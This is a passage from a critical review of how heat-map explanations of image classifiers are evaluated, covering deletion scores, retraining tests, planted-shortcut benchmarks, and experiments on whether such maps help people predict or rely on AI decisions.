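Benchmarks work well for image classifiers because the test photographs have labels. Researchers run every classifier on the same photographs and count the correct answers. They make heat maps because they don't know which pixels a large network relied on, so they have no correct answers to check the maps against.

Freiesleben and König see two reasonable ways to deal with this. Researchers could give up on benchmarks and evaluate explanations qualitatively, or they could derive each benchmark from the purpose of the explanation. Instead, some researchers define a formal property, optimise a new method for it, and then score older methods, often designed for other purposes, on the same property. Freiesleben and König call such benchmarks "advertisement space".

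When the correct heat map isn't known, researchers can have people draw a box around the object in each photograph, then check whether the map highlights the inside of the box. *RISE* (2018), which introduced a heat-map method of the same name, argues that such boxes can't show whether an explanation is faithful. A network might recognise goldfish by the bowl, and a correct map would then highlight the bowl and score poorly.

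### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* proposed two automatic scores that need no boxes, and both are now very common. The deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small patches and rank them by their heat-map scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patches with a fill, such as black, and record the model's confidence in the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image remains.
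4. Plot the confidence against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

With $n$ steps, and $c_k$ for the confidence after step $k$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}$$

A small area means that the confidence fell early, so the map had ranked the patches that mattered near the top. Here are invented numbers for two maps of an image with four patches:

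| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Insertion starts from an image that contains only the fill and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a large area under the curve is good.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps scored better on deletion and more spread-out maps scored better on insertion, where all secondary evidence helps to rebuild the prediction. It reports that RISE does best on insertion and its own method does best on deletion. It recommends deletion, with the reasonable argument that deletion starts from the original photograph while insertion starts from a black rectangle. But a reader who saw only one score would get the wrong impression of how the methods compare.

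### Removing and retraining

Both scores involve images unlike anything in the training data. Few photographs contain black squares, so the model's confidence could fall because information is missing or because the image is unusual.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tried to separate these causes with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset and trains a new network on what is left. The new network has been trained on images with blank pixels, so if its accuracy is still lower than the original network's, the removed pixels must have contained information about the label. Because training results vary by chance, the paper repeated the training five times for every method and amount of removal. It also tested the procedure on artificial data, where accuracy stayed level until removal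 reached 75%, when informative features began to disappear.

Because ROAR retrains the network, its score no longer describes the original one. Suppose a photograph contains two equally good clues and the network uses only one. A correct map highlights that clue, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to use the other. Accuracy doesn't change, so the map appears worthless. The ROAR paper acknowledges that with completely redundant features, accuracy might not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is in a map's top pixels but not in the remaining ones, which depends on the data as much as on the network.

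ROAR also seems to give better scores to blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, because retraining on larger ones would have taken too much computation. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are soft patches, did much better than these and slightly better than the paper's own method. When the paper smoothed the maps from its own method, the difference disappeared. This is probably because a network can predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurriness in ROAR and in a later variant called ROAD.

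### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the fill can matter. They trained a transformer to sort three-dimensional breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A transformer divides images into patches and uses attention weights to combine them. The team computed deletion scores for several heat-map methods and for a random map. Including the random map was sensible because several popular methods had done little better than random rankings in ROAR.

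They hid patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with black, with white, or with the darkest value in that scan. The black and white values were far outside the range found in the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, stops the network from drawing on the patch at all, so there is no need to paint anything. These are the deletion scores for four of the maps, where lower is better:

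| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from a random map (their 95% intervals overlap), but with attention masking it is far better. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful, is nominally worse than random with black fill but clearly better with attention masking.

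In the black column, a few black patches anywhere in the scan were probably enough to destroy the prediction, and after that it made no difference which patches a map had ranked highest. The scores are averages over the three classes, so a network whose output no longer depended on the scan would get one third. Every map in that column, including the random one, is close to this value.

In the results of Poolpol and colleagues, the way patches were hidden mainly changed the distance between the real maps and the random one. The ranking of the methods changed less, although the paper concludes that it depends strongly on how patches are hidden. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the first two places in all four columns, with differences between them well inside the margin of error, and HiResCAM came last of the real methods with all three painted fills. Someone who used only black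 fill would have wrongly concluded that none of these methods works on this network.

They prefer attention masking, partly because it separates the methods more clearly. This is reasonable, but a test can also separate methods for the wrong reasons, and attention masking only works with transformers.

The paper also compares maps that explain different things. Grad-CAM produces a map for a chosen class, such as "malignant", whereas some attention maps show what the network attends to regardless of class. Class-specific maps have an advantage when the score tracks confidence in one class. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random map's 0.512, and two plain attention methods now did better, at 0.407 and 0.413. Part of Grad-CAM's lead had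 therefore come from its maps being class-specific, though the averaged version also treats negative gradients differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect perfectly.

The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a faithful map should describe a network's reasoning whether or not the network is right, but the study doesn't show whether the same methods would rank first on a more accurate network.

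### Which fill to use

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025) tested the choice of fill more widely. It compared deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with each of 11 fills, including single colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one fill to another.

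They also prove that this happens even with linear models. If the fill is zero, the best possible rankings include those from gradient times input and integrated gradients. If the fill adds random noise to the existing value, the best ranking comes from the plain gradient. The lender's formula from earlier, $f = 2a - b$, shows why. For the applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, setting $a$ to zero changes the score by 2 and setting $b$ to zero changes it by 4, so $b$ matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score twice as much through $a$ as through $b$, so $a$ matters more. A deletion score is itself a measure of importance, and the methods that do best on it define importance in the same way. It is therefore a poor way to compare methods that define importance differently.

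Picard and colleagues then measured how far the altered images were from the training data, as the network represents them. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly normal. This supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*. Insertion rankings changed much less from fill to fill, but Picard and colleagues think this is because insertion mainly measures how quickly a map restores an image the network can recognise.

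A fill should remove information and keep the image normal, but none of the usual fills did both. Those that removed more information produced stranger images. Even images made entirely of fill were not neutral, since the network confidently predicted some class for most fills.

Picard and colleagues argue that using a generative model to paint a realistic background over the missing part can give a correct map a bad score. Their example is a well-known classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the map correctly highlights the snow, that snow is removed, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The prediction doesn't change, so the map scores badly.

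Their own solution is to construct, for each network, an artificial image that produces only zeros in the layer just before the output. Used as a fill, this image balances the two requirements better than the other fills they tested. That doesn't yet show that the resulting rankings are more correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this without an answer key.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found the fill less important. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, they used black fill and report that the trends stayed the same with blur, noise and several other fills. But they compared only five methods on each network, some with scores far apart, and changing the fill is less likely to reorder a short list with large gaps than a list of 15.

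### When the scores disagree

Deletion tests a map as an answer to "why husky?", but a user may want to know "why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "why a dog at all?". Elisha and colleagues were mainly interested in questions like these and proposed four new scores for them. One removes the regions that supposedly favour one class over another and tracks the difference between the two classes' probabilities.

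The new scores reversed some of the old results. For a standard image network on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, integrated gradients did better than SHAP on deletion (18.2 against 20.2, lower is better) but worse on all four new scores. On the one just described, it scored 13.5 against SHAP's 16.1 (higher is better). Some of this reversal may be due to Elisha and colleagues adapting SHAP to answer contrastive questions. Both results could also be right, since the scores measure different things.

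Iterated integrated attributions, a method that several of the same researchers had introduced in 2023, did best on all four new scores but came third on an existing contrastive score called CDROP. Elisha and colleagues took this as evidence that CDROP is flawed, because the result didn't fit how focused and contrastive the method's maps looked. Their technical objections to CDROP may well be right. But a benchmark is supposed to replace judging maps by their appearance, and a score can't count as evidence for a method if researchers distrust it whenever that method loses. Freiesleben and König complained about a similar practice.

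These disagreements matter more because the methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also say that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

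### Controls that never consult the model

Even without a known answer, one can check whether a heat map does better than something that can't be an explanation. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, July 2026) makes this comparison for networks that detect AI-generated photographs in online reviews. Marketplaces grant refunds based on such photographs, and a moderator who rejects one may have to justify the decision on appeal, so Kuturin and colleagues wanted to know whether a heat map could serve as evidence.

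They used three controls that don't involve the detection network: random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture, and the output of an edge detector. For each map, they blurred regions in order of their scores and measured how much the network's output fell on average. They then subtracted the fall for a random map of the same photograph, and accepted a map only if the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero.

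The results depended on the detector. The first detector had learned to rely on traces of file compression, and it classified 96 of 100 photographs with AI-edited regions as real. On these photographs, none of the maps beat the random one. With an improved detector, 12 of the 15 explanation methods beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and 8 did on 60 fully generated ones. The centre blob and the edge map did not beat it on either set.

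The first detector almost always gave a confident "real", and hiding parts of the photograph hardly affected its output, so there was nothing for a map to find. Its results therefore don't show that the methods are useless. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the detector. This also makes it unsafe to apply a ranking from one task to another. Grad-CAM was among the best methods on the breast scans, but here no variant of it was significantly better than random, and one was significantly worse than random on generated photographs. The evidence that a photograph is synthetic tends to be spread over the whole frame, which doesn't suit a method that highlights a few soft patches.

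The passing methods may also have done well partly because the test favours them. Occlusion, one of the two best, hides one region at a time and records how the output changes, which closely resembles the scoring procedure. On the improved detector, Kuturin and colleagues used only blur to fill regions. On the first detector, they had also tried the average colour, which reversed the sign of the advantage for a family of their own methods. They say that a map must beat a random one to be a faithful explanation, but that doing so does not prove it is faithful.

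For the edited photographs, they also had something like an answer key, because they knew which region the editing program was supposed to change. On one measure of overlap with that region, the random map scored 0.170, occlusion 0.256 and the centre blob 0.462. The best of their methods scored 0.466, no real improvement on the blob. Another of their methods passed the blurring test on both kinds of photograph but scored 0.138 for overlap, lower than the random map.

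The centre blob does well because edits, particularly large ones, are often near the middle. The key is also imprecise, because for one of the three editing programs, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the requested region. More fundamentally, the key shows where the photograph was edited, not what the network responded to. It is still better than a box drawn by hand, which has the same weakness.

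### Planting the answer

Researchers can get a proper answer key by building the dataset themselves. They decide which features are informative, train a network on the data, and check whether the heat map highlights those features. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) used this approach to re-examine one of the best-known successes of heat maps. In 2019, researchers had used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on images of one class. Many people took this as proof that heat maps can reveal shortcuts.

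Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

- **Shortcut.** A translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced.** The same watermark appears on half of each, so it says nothing about the animal.
- **None.** No photograph has a watermark.

They trained 25 networks on each version. Then they tested the first group on the balanced photographs to confirm that it had learned the shortcut. For these shortcut networks, the probability of giving a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three versions.

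Next, they produced heat maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods, and calculated

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average importance inside the watermark area}}{\text{average importance over the whole image}}$$

This ratio was about 2 for all three groups when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. If heat maps reveal what a network has learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the shortcut networks. The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the shortcut group or the balanced group explained 2% or 3%. The heat maps assigned the watermark the most importance for the networks trained without any watermarks.

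Clark and colleagues attribute this to salience, how much a structure stands out from the rest of the picture. An edge detector also gave the watermark area much higher values when the watermark was present. In another test, they reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. Yet two of the five methods now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three groups of networks. One would expect this of methods that multiply by the input.

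These results do not fully support Clark and colleagues' conclusion that the maps are largely independent of the network. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked photographs (0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.90), so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful map should show that. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each score, although the earlier tests with random weights had found that signs change much more than sizes. They studied one type of network, with each method at its default settings, and acknowledge that the maps may sometimes have given the animals as much importance as the watermark.

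The comparison between shortcut and balanced networks is harder to dismiss. The watermark strongly affected the shortcut networks' decisions and had little effect on the balanced networks' accuracy, but for most methods the distributions of the ratio were hard to tell apart. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted could not have told which kind of network she had. In the horse example, the map drew attention to a real shortcut, but it might have highlighted the watermark just as brightly without one.

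### Whether planted answers represent real use

The salience result is also a problem for other benchmarks with planted answers. If a researcher adds an artificial lesion to a scan and the lesion is brighter than the surrounding tissue, a method that only highlights bright spots will score very well. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

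Researchers who plant a feature also can't assume that the network learned it. A network trained on the shortcut photographs could have ignored the watermark and looked only at the animals. Clark and colleagues tested for this by changing the association and found that accuracy fell. Any such benchmark should include this check. They left the cats and dogs uncontrolled because nobody has a complete list of the informative features in a real dataset.

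Planted answers are also simpler than many real ones. A watermark occupies a small, definite area, which is ideal for a heat map. The shortcut that Kuturin and colleagues found in their detector was a trace of file compression that ran through the entire picture, so no heat map could have outlined it. They discovered it by converting the generated photographs to the same file format as the real ones, after which the detector's score on their main measure dropped from 0.9999 out of 1 to 0.73. Success on a planted watermark would therefore be weak evidence that a method can find shortcuts in general. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't identify a shortcut in these ideal conditions is unlikely to do better when the shortcut is faint or spread out.

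Deletion scores and planted answers can also contradict each other without either being wrong. Clark and colleagues point out that maps highlighting suppressor variables score well on deletion, because removing these variables does change the model's output. The same highlighting is scored as an error when the answer key lists only the features associated with the label.

### Choosing the benchmark by its purpose

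Freiesleben and König's second option was to define the benchmark by the explanation's purpose. This provides something close to a ground truth, because one can usually observe whether an explanation served its purpose without knowing which pixels the network used. If the purpose is to find shortcuts, for example, one could train some networks with a shortcut and some without, give a developer only the heat maps, and count how often the developer correctly identifies the networks trained with the shortcut. The five methods in the watermark study would probably do badly on this test, whatever their deletion scores. For explanations meant to show people how to get a better decision, Freiesleben and König would accept either an experiment or a carefully argued list of requirements.

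The purpose of an explanation can also help researchers choose the fill. A radiologist who asks whether a lesion caused the verdict "malignant" wants to know how the network would have classified the same breast with healthy tissue in place of the lesion. A scan with the lesion blacked out is the wrong comparison, although a realistic replacement may be difficult to produce.

It even makes the boxes that *RISE* rejected legitimate for some uses. If the radiologist only wants a map to direct her attention to the lesion, an expert's outline is the correct answer, whatever the network relied on. But the heat map must then be compared with networks trained specifically to locate lesions, not just with other heat maps. Kuturin and colleagues accept the first point. They offer their best map to moderators as a way to locate edits, not as an explanation, and they haven't tested whether it helps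 a moderator decide.

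## Experiments with people: whether heat maps help or only persuade

A moderator who has to decide whether a photograph is fake might find a heat map convincing, learn from it how the detector works, or make better decisions with it. Experimenters measure these separate benefits in different ways. They can ask people how much they like or trust an explanation. They can show people some explanations and then ask them to predict the model's output for new inputs (forward simulation). Or they can let people do a task with the model's help and count the correct decisions.

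Ratings, performance tests and computed scores often give different results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kares and colleagues of three heat-map methods, in which no single method came out best on all three measures.

### What a high rating measures

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to get cleaner gradient maps by changing the network instead of the map's formula. They trained networks on images altered to fool them (adversarial training) and added a step that blurs the network's internal grids. The resulting maps highlight fewer pixels and look more coherent. Participants in a 65-person study rated them as more sufficient and more trustworthy.

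A person who rates a heat map sees the photograph and the colours, but not the network's calculations. She can judge whether the map is plausible, meaning that the highlighted region would be enough for her to recognise the object. To judge whether it is faithful, she would have to know how the output changes when the highlighted pixels change. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, she would probably give a poor rating to a faithful map, which highlights the snow, and a good rating to an unfaithful map that highlights the dog's face.

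Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD rather than inferring it from the ratings, and report that the blurring did not reduce it. ROAD is one of the removal tests that reportedly favour blurry maps.

Anyone who chose a network by how trustworthy people rated its maps could also easily end up with a less accurate one. On ImageNette, a small collection of ordinary photographs, the normally trained network classified 96.3% of images correctly, and the one with adversarial training and blurring 66.6%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool.

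### Explanations with nothing in them

Psychologists call an explanation placebic if it contains no information. The term comes from a 1978 experiment in which Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people at a photocopier were about as likely to let someone with a small job go first if she said "because I have to make copies" as if she gave a real reason. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a small 2019 study in which Eiband and colleagues added placebic explanations to a prototype nutrition app. The placebic explanations raised people's trust about as much as real ones did.

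If empty explanations have this effect in general, a new method will nearly always look better in an experiment that compares it with no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues tried to demonstrate this with chess. Online workers practised up to ten puzzles with a program that recommended a move after a mistake, then solved up to five without help. One group got only the recommendation. The other two also got an explanation, which was either placebic, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or useful, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

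Explanations did not increase satisfaction with the program as expected. Satisfaction was about the same in all three groups, and if anything slightly higher without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They also take the similar ratings of placebic and useful explanations as support for their hypothesis that both are equally satisfying. But with only 67 people in those two groups, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The study measured satisfaction, not trust, so its results do not contradict Eiband's. They are, however, evidence against the broad claim in the study's own abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality.

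People who had read useful explanations did better on the test puzzles than people who had read placebic ones, but they did not rate their explanations as having more explanatory power. On a score that combined speed with the number of moves, they averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for the placebic group (p = 0.024). The group without explanations scored 0.110, and its difference from the group with useful explanations was not statistically significant. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, which makes the comparison less reliable.

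They wrote the explanations by hand as chess lessons, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about heat maps. A placebic heat map would highlight at random, like those in the hotel-review experiment.

### Learning to predict a model

Forward simulation is harder to fake than a rating, but when the images are photographs, participants may predict correctly without using the explanation, since anyone can recognise a dog without looking at the heat map. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using curves that people have no intuitions about.

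Each curve had 200 points and wandered up and down at random. Baer and colleagues added a bump 30 points wide somewhere along it, upward for class A and downward for class B. The random peaks and valleys were about as large as the bump, so it was hard to find without help. A heat map marked its position but not its direction. Participants had to predict how an AI would classify each curve. There was no AI, and the bump's direction determined the class, so the researchers knew the correct heat map exactly.

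Baer and colleagues divided 200 online participants into four groups. One group saw heat maps centred on the bump. For the other three, they shifted the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump, and changed nothing else about the maps. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the right answer after each, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get 50% right.

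| Overlap with the true region | People | Average accuracy | Difference from 100% overlap, in points (95% interval) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

Maps with 70% or 55% overlap were clearly worse than correct ones. For maps with 85% overlap, the interval runs from a large loss to a slight gain, so about 50 people per group were too few to tell whether these maps were also worse.

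Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. Their evidence that further errors make little difference is a test that ruled out a drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55%. But the 70% group was already less than five points above guessing, so it had almost no room to get worse. The two drops between 100% and 70% were about the same size (6.6 and 8.1 points), so a steady decline that stops at chance level fits the data as well as a threshold does.

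Participants' scores also varied in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the answers right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75%. Less correct maps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned to do the task. Only 12 of the 23 who did well could describe the pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to use the map without understanding the rule, or they may have found the shape of a curve hard to put into words.

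People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 55% group, whose predictions were barely better than guesses, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct maps. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the maps were fully correct. When the maps contained errors, there was usually almost no correlation, so the ratings gave little warning of poor understanding.

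These results partly support the usual assumption behind computational metrics, since more correct maps helped more people predict the AI when nothing else about the maps changed. Earlier studies had not found this link. Baer and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between metric scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Colin and colleagues found no clear relationship in a forward-simulation experiment, and on some datasets people did worse with the supposedly more correct maps. Those studies could have missed a real effect of correctness because they compared real methods, whose maps also differ in complexity and appearance and often had similar scores.

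But a better score does not guarantee a benefit to users. In this experiment, improving a method from 55% to 70% overlap would have helped them very little, and more than half of the people with perfect maps failed to reach 80% accuracy. Nobody knows where existing methods would fall on this scale, or how a deletion score would translate into overlap. The experiment also had no group without a map, so it can't show whether the worst maps misled people or just didn't help.

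### Decisions with an AI's help

Most users want to make a good decision, and predicting what the model will do is at best a step towards that. The early experiments were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that an AI's recommendations improved people's decisions but that explaining the recommendations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. *HIVE* (2022), a set of experiments on explanations of image classifiers, similarly reported that explanations led people to believe incorrect predictions. Following an AI when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

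A simple formula shows why it matters. Let $q$ be the AI's accuracy, $a$ the share of its correct answers that people accept, and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. Their accuracy is then

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,r$$

Someone who accepts every AI answer has $a = 1$ and $r = 0$, so they score $q$, the same as the AI alone. To do better, people have to catch enough errors to more than make up for the correct answers they reject. An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing raises $a$ and lowers $r$.

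Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They had 27 students work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. Students answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing either a heat map or a language model's text explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

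Cohen and colleagues then compared five groups of 20 people on ten such puzzles. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer by itself or together with a text explanation, a heat map, or the probability the AI gave to each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten. People working alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Nearly all the benefit came from seeing the AI's answer. Someone who accepted it every time would have scored 60%, so none of the groups did noticeably better than the AI.

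The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of heat maps in either direction. With 20 people answering ten questions each, chance alone makes the difference between two groups uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. People with text explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people with probabilities. This difference would be important if it were real, but the test across all the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The heat maps and probabilities also came from a different model than the text explanations. The task doesn't suit heat maps particularly well either, since a map can show which panels mattered but not the rule that connects them.

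The result was very different for logical reasoning questions from an American law-school admission test. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six. None of the groups saw heat maps.

| Support | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
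| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People shown the language model's explanations accepted more correct answers and caught more errors. They were the only group in any of the three experiments to do clearly better than the AI. The experts' explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from the 2021 study by Bansal's group, helped far less. The later evidence therefore supports the earlier pessimism about heat maps on visual puzzles, but not about every explanation on every task.

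Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can check an argument about a logic question and notice where it goes wrong. This works even if the text only justifies the answer and does not describe how the model reached it. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether the explanations described how the model reached its answers.

### Experts and suitable tasks

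Defenders of heat maps can object that these experiments mostly tested novices on artificial tasks, while the maps are meant for trained users whose work involves looking at particular places in an image or signal. The experiment with the curves gives this objection some support, because its task depended entirely on location and, after 20 practice trials, nearly half of the participants with correct maps could predict the AI well. But experiments with experts are rare and tend to be very small.

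Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with experience in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions with the help of a model that first predicts clinical features, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then uses them to predict whether the condition is malignant. All participants saw these features and could change them with sliders to see how the prediction changed. Half also saw heat maps. The group with heat maps was right 81.7% of the time and the other group 75.0%.

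Each group made 60 diagnoses, so the difference is four diagnoses, 49 correct against 45. Furby and colleagues report p = 0.09 from a one-tailed test, which only checks for a benefit from heat maps. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.18. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small. If the true difference is as large as the observed one, an experiment would need about 24 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is encouraging enough to justify that larger experiment, but it isn't evidence that the maps work.

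Participants may also have relied too much on the model. When they did not use the sliders, they agreed with the model on 82% of photographs, although it was right on only 70%. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its original prediction 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders help people judge how far to trust the model. However, people probably use the sliders when they already doubt the prediction, which would produce the same pattern.

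In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Those who saw the features the model had recognised, such as the total of their cards, chose better moves than those who saw only its advice (p = 0.042, again one-tailed). Adding heat maps did not consistently improve their choices further.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic of these experiments. It involved eight professionals who mark arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. They received suggestions from an AI, either from the start or as a check on their finished work. The "black box" version showed them only the suggestions, while the "white box" version added the model's confidence, its threshold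 for reporting an arousal, and an attribution display that marked the influential points on each signal.

Kraft and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of marked arousals that are correct (precision) and the share of true arousals that were found (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Their main finding is that when the professionals used the AI as a check, the white-box version improved performance by about 30% over the black-box version. This figure compares each team's F1 with the AI's own F1 on the same recording. The teams scored 0.59 with the white box and 0.52 with the black box, a difference of about 13%. The rest of the 30% comes from the AI's lower score on the white-box recording (0.66 against 0.75), which made the team look better by comparison. Every participant used the same recording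 for a given version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the patient. It also can't separate the effect of the attribution display from that of the confidence scores.

The choice of which labels to treat as correct matters even more. The 30% comes from a comparison with the labels used to train the AI. Against those labels, AI assistance of any kind raised the average F1 from 0.42 to 0.56. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the professionals' unaided markings and the original labels. Against this consensus, the average F1 was 0.57 both with and without the AI, because the professionals found more arousals with it but also marked more false ones. The consensus may slightly favour unaided work, since it includes the participants' own markings. Even so, the AI seems to have led the professionals to mark arousals in line with its training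 labels, which is an improvement only if those labels are right.

The professionals were much more enthusiastic than these results warrant. They rated their trust at 8.8 out of 10 for the white-box version, 7.3 for the black-box version and 8.4 for their own unaided scoring. All eight said the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions, but they seldom deleted markings, and they added more of the AI's suggestions when these came with explanations. One participant said 95% of the AI's markings were correct, but only about 35% were correct by the consensus, and 62% by the AI's own training labels. With the AI's help, this participant's false alarms rose from 156 to 236. The white-box version also took about twice as long, although Kraft and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with practice.

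Other research is mixed on who benefits. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists made more accurate decisions with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. This supports trained people using heat maps on suitable tasks. Kraft and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. The people most likely to benefit may therefore be those least able to notice a bad explanation. Baer and colleagues cite a bird identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately wrong explanations harmed non-experts most.

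## Reports from use: finding model faults with explanations

The participants in these experiments mostly used explanations to judge single predictions. Developers can also use explanations to look for faults in the model, and the best evidence that heat maps are useful comes from cases where this worked.

### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns in the image and feeds the summary to a linear model. Nothing in their test scores for horses suggested a problem. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a category above other pictures,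 was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the deep network.

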